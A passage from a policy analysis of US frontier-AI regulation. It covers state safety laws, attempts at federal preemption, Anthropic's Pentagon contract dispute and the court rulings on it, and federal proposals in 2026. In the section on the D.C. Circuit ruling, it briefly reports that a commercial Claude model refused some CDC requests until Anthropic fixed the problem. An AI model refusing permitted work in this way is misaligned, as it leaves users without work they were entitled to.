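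The cost of complying also grows with the number of states. Each state could define a frontier model or a safety incident differently and set its own deadlines, forms and penalties. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of these rules, but a start-up may not be able to. The German Marshall Fund quoted Trump's officials warning of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." Their allies in the industry added that the delay would help China. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for an AI industry super PAC, asked in an interview whether Americans would prefer the United States or China to control the technology (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

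The argument for federal rather than state regulation is especially strong for catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic would spread across state borders. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and CAISI, the federal testing center, already has agreements with developers and experience with their models. California's emergency office would need years to build similar expertise. The federal government also certifies aircraft for the whole country, and few people want each state to run its own car crash tests.

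Some supporters of state laws also accept part of the case for uniform rules. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said it would prefer federal rules but that AI development would not pause until Congress acted. SB 53 itself overrides new city and county rules on the same subject, and it lets the state's emergency office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict.

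But state frontier laws are a poor example of a patchwork. New York copied most of California's text, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as well. The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from the main duties. The complaint is more convincing for laws on hiring, privacy and chatbots, which differ more between states and affect many more companies. The aircraft comparison also assumes a federal standard, but in 2025 the main proposals in Congress would have blocked state laws without replacing them with any rules for frontier models.

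### The ten-year moratorium and the 99–1 vote

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and budget bill by 215–214. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. It would have covered laws on biased hiring software as well as any frontier safety law that California or New York might pass. Some members who voted for the bill did not know about the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she would have voted no if she had read it.

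Republican leaders put the ban on state AI laws in a budget reconciliation bill to avoid a filibuster, but every provision in such a bill must affect the budget more than incidentally. Senator Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, which states could in theory refuse.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator whose vote mattered most. Nashville's musicians worry about software that imitates their voices, and Tennessee had passed a law against it in 2024. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws that protected children or people's voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics, including Steve Bannon and his allies, argued that companies would use that phrase to challenge almost any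 law. Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30 and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium.

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium by 99–1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a repost of a National Review article, credited Blackburn with leading the fight and described pushback from both conservative and liberal groups.

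Fewer Republican senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew he would lose. Two days earlier he had apparently been close to a majority, and a handful of Republicans decided the outcome.

The compromise that Blackburn abandoned would have protected state laws on children and likenesses, but not laws on frontier models. If it had passed, states that accepted the broadband money could not have enforced a law like SB 53 for five years.

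### The defense bill and the December 2025 order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again circulated language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and members are reluctant to vote against. Trump publicly demanded one federal standard, complaining that states were trying to build diversity ideology into AI models and produce "Woke AI." Governors, attorneys general and conservative activists objected again, and in early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the measure.

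On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main threats to the states. One is an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The other is that states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to broadband grants left over after networks are built, about half of a $42 billion program. In the order, Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws, and told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

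Under the order, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or violates the First Amendment by forcing developers to change truthful outputs or disclose information. The first argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that restricted the sale of pork from pigs raised in other states. The second is weak against frontier safety laws because Trump had revoked the main federal reporting rules. The forced-disclosure argument is the most serious threat to SB 53 and RAISE, because both laws mostly require developers to publish and report information.

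A draft of the order that leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe. The signed version left that passage out and used Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. The Colorado law was an easier target for a Republican president because he could present the dispute as one about diversity and free speech. The order still defined offending laws broadly enough to include SB 53, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* called a top target in Washington. As with Biden's order, opponents made rules on catastrophic risk unpopular by grouping them with unpopular rules on bias.

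The industry also used the effective altruist label. Vlasto, whose super PAC had chosen Bores's run for Congress as its first target, told Weigel that Bores was acting for the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents were looking for a "boogeyman." Vlasto had once worked for the Democrat Chuck Schumer, so not everyone who attached the label to RAISE was a Republican.

### Republicans who opposed preemption

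Conservatives who fought the moratorium, the defense bill provision or both had different reasons, and few of them mentioned catastrophe.

| Opponent | Main reasons | Was catastrophic risk among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn | Child safety; imitation of artists' voices and likenesses | No |
| Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors, June 2025 | States' right to protect their residents | No |
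| Forty attorneys general from both parties, May 2025 | Fraud, deepfakes, harm to children, loss of enforcement powers | No |
| Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, November 2025 | Federalism, censorship, children, data centers' use of power and water; he called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech | No |
| Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights; nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | In part |
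| Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies | Family, religion, workers, human dignity | No |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Jobs, children, federalism, distrust of technology companies | Yes, in his other proposals |
| Steve Bannon | Distrust of technology companies, jobs, loss of control over superintelligent AI | Yes |

These politicians agreed on federalism. Greene, for example, wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else." Many Republican states had passed AI laws, usually on deepfakes or children, and a governor could defend those laws without taking a position on frontier models.

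The religious and social conservatives had a different objection, though it is easily confused with concern about catastrophe because both can sound apocalyptic. Toscano told the National Review writer whose article was reposted by Point of View that software posing as a friend, therapist or priest was an attack on what it means to be human. A chatbot could do that harm without the ability to design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. SB 53 would therefore do almost nothing about Toscano's complaint, though a law on companion chatbots might satisfy him.

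Hawley raised both kinds of concern. He investigated Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children and warned a conservative conference about AI's effects on jobs and human dignity. He and Richard Blumenthal also proposed that the Energy Department evaluate the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. In October 2025, Bannon went further and signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

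Safety groups worked to hold the coalition together. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist, runs one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called Trump's base a cornerstone of the movement. Both men had an interest in describing the coalition as broad and durable, but the fights over the budget and defense bills partly support that description. Many Republicans were willing to oppose Trump on AI when they could say they were protecting children, workers or their own states.

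The coalition was less reliable protection for frontier safety laws, because a preemption bill that spared state laws on children and deepfakes would answer most of the objections in the table. Trump's advisers seem to have recognized this, since the December order said their proposed bill should not override state child safety laws.

### How the laws stand in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The revisions to RAISE are the only major amendments to any of these laws so far. There is not yet much evidence of how SB 53 works in practice, because California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 1, 2027. The state's first advice on whether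 to change the law's thresholds is due the same day.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's new AI office opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Justice Department's first major case challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged the law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have hurried the Legislature, but they can't fully explain the change, because Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it and the Legislature had already postponed it once.

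The FTC voted in July to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC had won a court ruling invalidating a state AI law.

xAI's challenge to another California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they use to train their models, could matter more for SB 53. A district court refused to block the requirement, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argues there that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If the appeals court ruled that requiring this disclosure violated the First Amendment, companies could use the same argument against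 SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports. A ruling for California would make such a challenge harder.

Congress has not preempted any of these laws, but members have put preemption clauses in several 2026 drafts, including a bipartisan House proposal that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A bill that only blocks state laws is unlikely under the new Democratic majorities, and a strict federal law is unlikely because Trump could veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw this deadlock as an opportunity for light federal rules.

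State laws may become less similar. In September, Hochul said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If New York adopted such a requirement and California did not, the companies' complaint about a patchwork would be much more convincing.

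## Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had endorsed the law. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Less than five months later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security after a separate argument about how the military could use Claude.

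### Regulatory capture and "woke AI"

Sacks was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Sacks evidently thought such warnings served a commercial purpose.

The accusation of regulatory capture fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties apply to Anthropic and not to start-ups. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over a large rival with weaker safety procedures, since it already published much of what the law requires. The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state AI regulation is harder to defend. Although the company opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, it had been ambivalent about SB 1047, and legislators in both parties were writing bills on deepfakes and children without its help.

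Sacks also accused the company of producing "woke AI," according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Researchers can test that claim against Claude's answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited a January 2025 study by the conservative Manhattan Institute, which found Claude less politically biased than most major competitors' models. Amodei chose which studies to cite, and he conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply, but his evidence was better than what Sacks offered in his posts.

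Anthropic had ties to Democrats and to effective altruism. It had hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of Biden's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. Crouse wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (September 2025) that Anthropic's public distance from Trump set it apart from its competitors. When Sacks attacked Anthropic, its defenders included Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). A Republican could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was closer to the Democrats, but that doesn't show whether SB 53 was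 a good law.

### Anthropic's reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which listed the company's work with the government: a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. Amodei also wrote that he had attended an energy summit with Trump, that Anthropic employed Republicans as well as Democrats, and that former senior Trump officials sat on its advisory council.

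Anthropic had also welcomed much of Trump's AI Action Plan, including its proposals on data centers and safety testing. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic asked for two additions: strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Amodei sided with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who opposed letting China buy advanced American chips.

Amodei's statement made the disagreements sound smaller than they were. He described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment," but the administration kept looking for other ways to block state AI laws. In December he met Trump officials and a bipartisan group of senators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the meetings as an attempt to repair relations with the White House. By then Anthropic was also arguing with the Pentagon.

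### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

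In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of putting it on a new military AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone.

Amodei supported the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human involvement, a judgment that could change as models improved. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that Congress had written existing law before AI could assemble scattered records about millions of people, so "lawful" surveillance might include more than the public expected. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

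The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier decide how the military could use its product. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Amodei's concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. If that is what they proposed, a commander could reasonably object to waiting for a software company's permission during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

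The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The two sides still disagreed about who would interpret words like "surveillance" and "autonomous" in hard cases, and about whether a promise by current officials would bind later ones, though his statement made their practical disagreement look small.

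### The designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, a designation that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which Republicans had accused Biden of abusing to regulate AI, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

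Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism.'" He ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

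The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In a four-page justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Yet on March 4 he wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

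### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
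| Did the court find retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond first. She relied heavily on the timing and wording of the government's statements. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns in two years of using Claude under similar limits. The government conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other AI models whose workings are opaque, and had no evidence to rebut Anthropic's showing that the company could not reach or alter a model once the military had installed it.

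The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had quietly refused its terms, and pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any contracts. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating over the terms while punishing the company. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the government had gone much further. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

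The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of that argument. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model's training might cause such a shutdown, though a contract term could not. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But any company's model could fail this way, so the example is a stronger argument for the Pentagon to test models than for treating Anthropic as a special risk.

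The appeals judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier must have bad intentions to be a risk. The majority read "manipulate" to cover any skillful control of a product, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn an openly negotiated license term into a security threat. The group had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's definition.

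After the rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, but Lin's decision blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

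### Military limits, safety laws and party

On February 27, the day of Trump's post, Amodei wrote in a memo to employees that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its limits on military use. Someone could easily agree with Anthropic about one of these and not the others, but commentators often treat them as a single dispute, and Hegseth encouraged this in his post.

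The military limits were contract terms. SB 53 does not regulate the Pentagon, and a company could comply with it fully while selling software for autonomous weapons. The limits also had little to do with effective altruism, despite Hegseth's phrase. Civil libertarians objected to mass surveillance long before that movement existed, and Amodei's argument about weapons was mostly about reliability.

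Anthropic and Sacks quarreled over the company's support for legislation. Sacks was concerned with start-ups and state laws, not military operations, and the administration tolerated the disagreement for months while the Pentagon used Claude. Even by Lin's account, the speech that provoked the punishment was mainly Amodei's criticism of the Pentagon's terms. She relied little on Amodei's endorsement of SB 53 in her reasoning.

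Partisan identity is the hardest of the three to identify, because Anthropic's opponents could infer it from its staff, its friends or its policies. Its spending in the 2026 elections and Amodei's call that September for slower AI development gave them more to cite. But Hegseth and Trump had already labeled the company on the same day in February, seven months before the Pentagon's "Americanism" post. Hegseth called it effective altruist and Trump called it "woke". Neither label describes a contract term, but Republicans who knew nothing about military AI could tell from them which side to take.

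OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a partial test of how much the labels mattered. OpenAI announced it within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and said that its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told his employees that the promised safeguards were "safety theater." If he was right, the Pentagon had refused real limits from both companies and probably rejected Anthropic's terms because of their substance. If OpenAI's limits were as firm as those Anthropic wanted, the Pentagon accepted from one company what it had rejected from another, and hostility to Anthropic is a likely reason. Either way, a disagreement over terms doesn't explain why the government had to punish Anthropic as well as stop buying from it.

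### How each party responded

Elected officials from both parties criticized the Pentagon. Senator Thom Tillis, the only Republican who had voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, criticized it in February for conducting the dispute in public. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused it of bullying an American company. Tillis was retiring and had less to fear from Trump than most of his Republican colleagues, so his criticism is weak evidence of what they thought.

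The court briefs show more clearly that Anthropic had support on the right. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from the American Civil Liberties Union and Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama. It also lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which had fought Wiener's bills in California, also backed Anthropic. They could oppose safety legislation and still think the government should not punish a company over contract terms. The only outside brief listed for the government came from Thayer, although the Justice Department was already arguing the government's case.

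The judges, too, split only partly along party lines. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both members of the appeals majority, Katsas and Neomi Rao. But Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The legal briefs and court rulings are weak evidence of what voters think. A partisan gap in polls about Anthropic would also be hard to interpret, because people who first heard of the company from Trump's post might be answering based on their opinion of Trump.

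### The cost of backing safety rules

The designation led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. In seeking relief from the court, Anthropic forecast that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's injunction in March prevented much of the damage. The government also kept working with Anthropic where it needed to. In April, White House officials discussed the company's new Mythos model with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use the model.

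Almost none of this harm came from Anthropic's support for SB 53. The identifiable harm from that endorsement was Sacks's hostility and the time Amodei spent answering it. In the nine months before Amodei replied, Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion. The company's politics may have made the Pentagon less patient or the penalty harsher, but the legal record isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of refusing the contract terms and criticizing them in public.

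Other companies may be deterred anyway. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. An executive deciding whether to endorse a state safety bill has a similar reason for caution. She may know that Anthropic lost its military business over surveillance and weapons, but the defense secretary also blamed "effective altruism," so she can't be sure which of her company's positions would bring the same response.

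## Federal proposals on frontier AI in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outside partners received them. Sixteen months earlier, he had ended Biden's requirement that companies report on such models. In the months after the June order, members of Congress from both parties pressed for binding rules on frontier developers, but Congress had passed none by early December.

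### The June order

Trump nearly signed the order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI czar, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Trump canceled the ceremony and said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China. The version he signed in June was nearly identical, except that it cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30.

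"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Sacks used it against a draft from a Republican White House, so he was attacking a faction, not the Democratic Party. Trump signed the shorter version within two weeks, and he seems to have cared more about the length of the delay than about who had asked for it.

The administration became interested in testing partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the model's release partly inspired the May draft. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only about three months before Trump signed the order.

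The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early to protect critical infrastructure.

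| | Biden's order, revoked in January 2025 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological data | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and others | Hacking |
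| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury Department, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |
| License to release a model | Not required | Not required, and the order says it authorizes none |
| Provisions on bias and workers | Several sections | None |

Trump's June order resembles the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with Biden's AI Safety Institute in August 2024 more than it resembles the Biden reporting rules he revoked. Like those agreements, it gives the government voluntary access to models before release. Officials can examine a model directly, whereas the reporting rules gave them only paperwork. But developers can decline, and the order doesn't cover a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

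The wording of Trump's order also distanced him from Biden. The order never uses the word "safety," and its opening section praises the administration for removing constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on developers. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) noted that officials contrasted Biden's supposedly top-down approach with their own work "hand-in-hand with American industry."

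Critics outside the administration responded much as they had to earlier policies. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that companies would really be free to refuse. He warned that officials could later use the open-ended order to control the output of AI systems. Thierer had made similar complaints about Biden's order, so his objection to federal power over AI evidently doesn't depend on which party holds the presidency.

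### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill together with two more members from each party. They first called it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and later the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it assessed models for catastrophic risk, protected unreleased weights from theft, and handled risks from models it used internally. The revenue threshold is the same as in California's SB 53, as are the casualty and damage figures that Roll Call reported for a catastrophic risk. But the federal penalties would be much larger, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, compared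 with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

Obernolte was therefore willing to sponsor the core of a law that California Democrats had written. In exchange, his bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. Illinois, for instance, could restrict how employers use a chatbot to screen job applicants but probably could not tell the chatbot's developer how to train it.

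Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which in practice meant replacing them with one federal law. The office argued that the federal government was better placed to handle transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The bill would also override California's law on disclosing training data.

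Safety groups with ties to both parties opposed the preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist at the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify blocking the states. The three-year limit partly addresses Carson's complaint because states would regain their powers when it ended. But frontier models can change a lot in three years, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first year would have to persuade Congress to act.

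Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill's sponsors sought support from both parties, but it had few enthusiastic allies outside Congress.

### The alarm of September 2026

In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Coxon resigned partly because AI developers themselves sincerely thought the technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about existential risk. Within days, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company were calling for slower development, and on Monday, September 14, AI-related stocks fell around the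 world.

Speaking in Ireland that Sunday, Trump dismissed the warnings and blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen." Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, noted that it was unclear whom he meant, since the warnings came from the heads of the country's leading AI companies. On Monday, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, "no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA," and compared it to his two impeachments. In another post, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

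The comparison with Russia and impeachment was the clearest party cue that any president had given on AI risk. Trump's supporters already had strong opinions about those disputes, and he was telling them to think about AI in the same way. He said much less about the companies' evidence. Existing law let prosecutors punish someone who used AI to break into a computer, but it did not require any developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

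Trump and Sacks also gave incompatible reasons for distrusting the companies. In his hoax post, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks and other accelerationists again accused the companies of regulatory capture. A strict rule might hurt every AI company, and a badly drafted one might help the largest, but the same rule would be unlikely to both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them.

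House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies that wanted to slow down should do so, but that a government moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution" but did not want Congress to rush into rules it didn't understand. He proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

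Johnson was right that nothing prevented Anthropic from slowing down by itself. But if Anthropic paused for six months and its rivals did not, it would lose customers and the most capable models would keep improving at other companies. Johnson accepted this reasoning for countries, arguing that the United States should not slow down alone because China would carry on, but he didn't explain why it failed to apply to companies. His case against a moratorium also did not apply to proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, which required published safety plans and did not stop development.

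Democrats responded with more urgency but had no common plan. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a caucus meeting on AI, and former President Barack Obama privately urged the party to make it a top priority. Democrats' ideas ranged from federal reviews of OpenAI's models to a complete ban on superintelligence. Supporters of both parties could see that Democratic leaders were taking the warnings more seriously than Trump was.

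### Support across party lines

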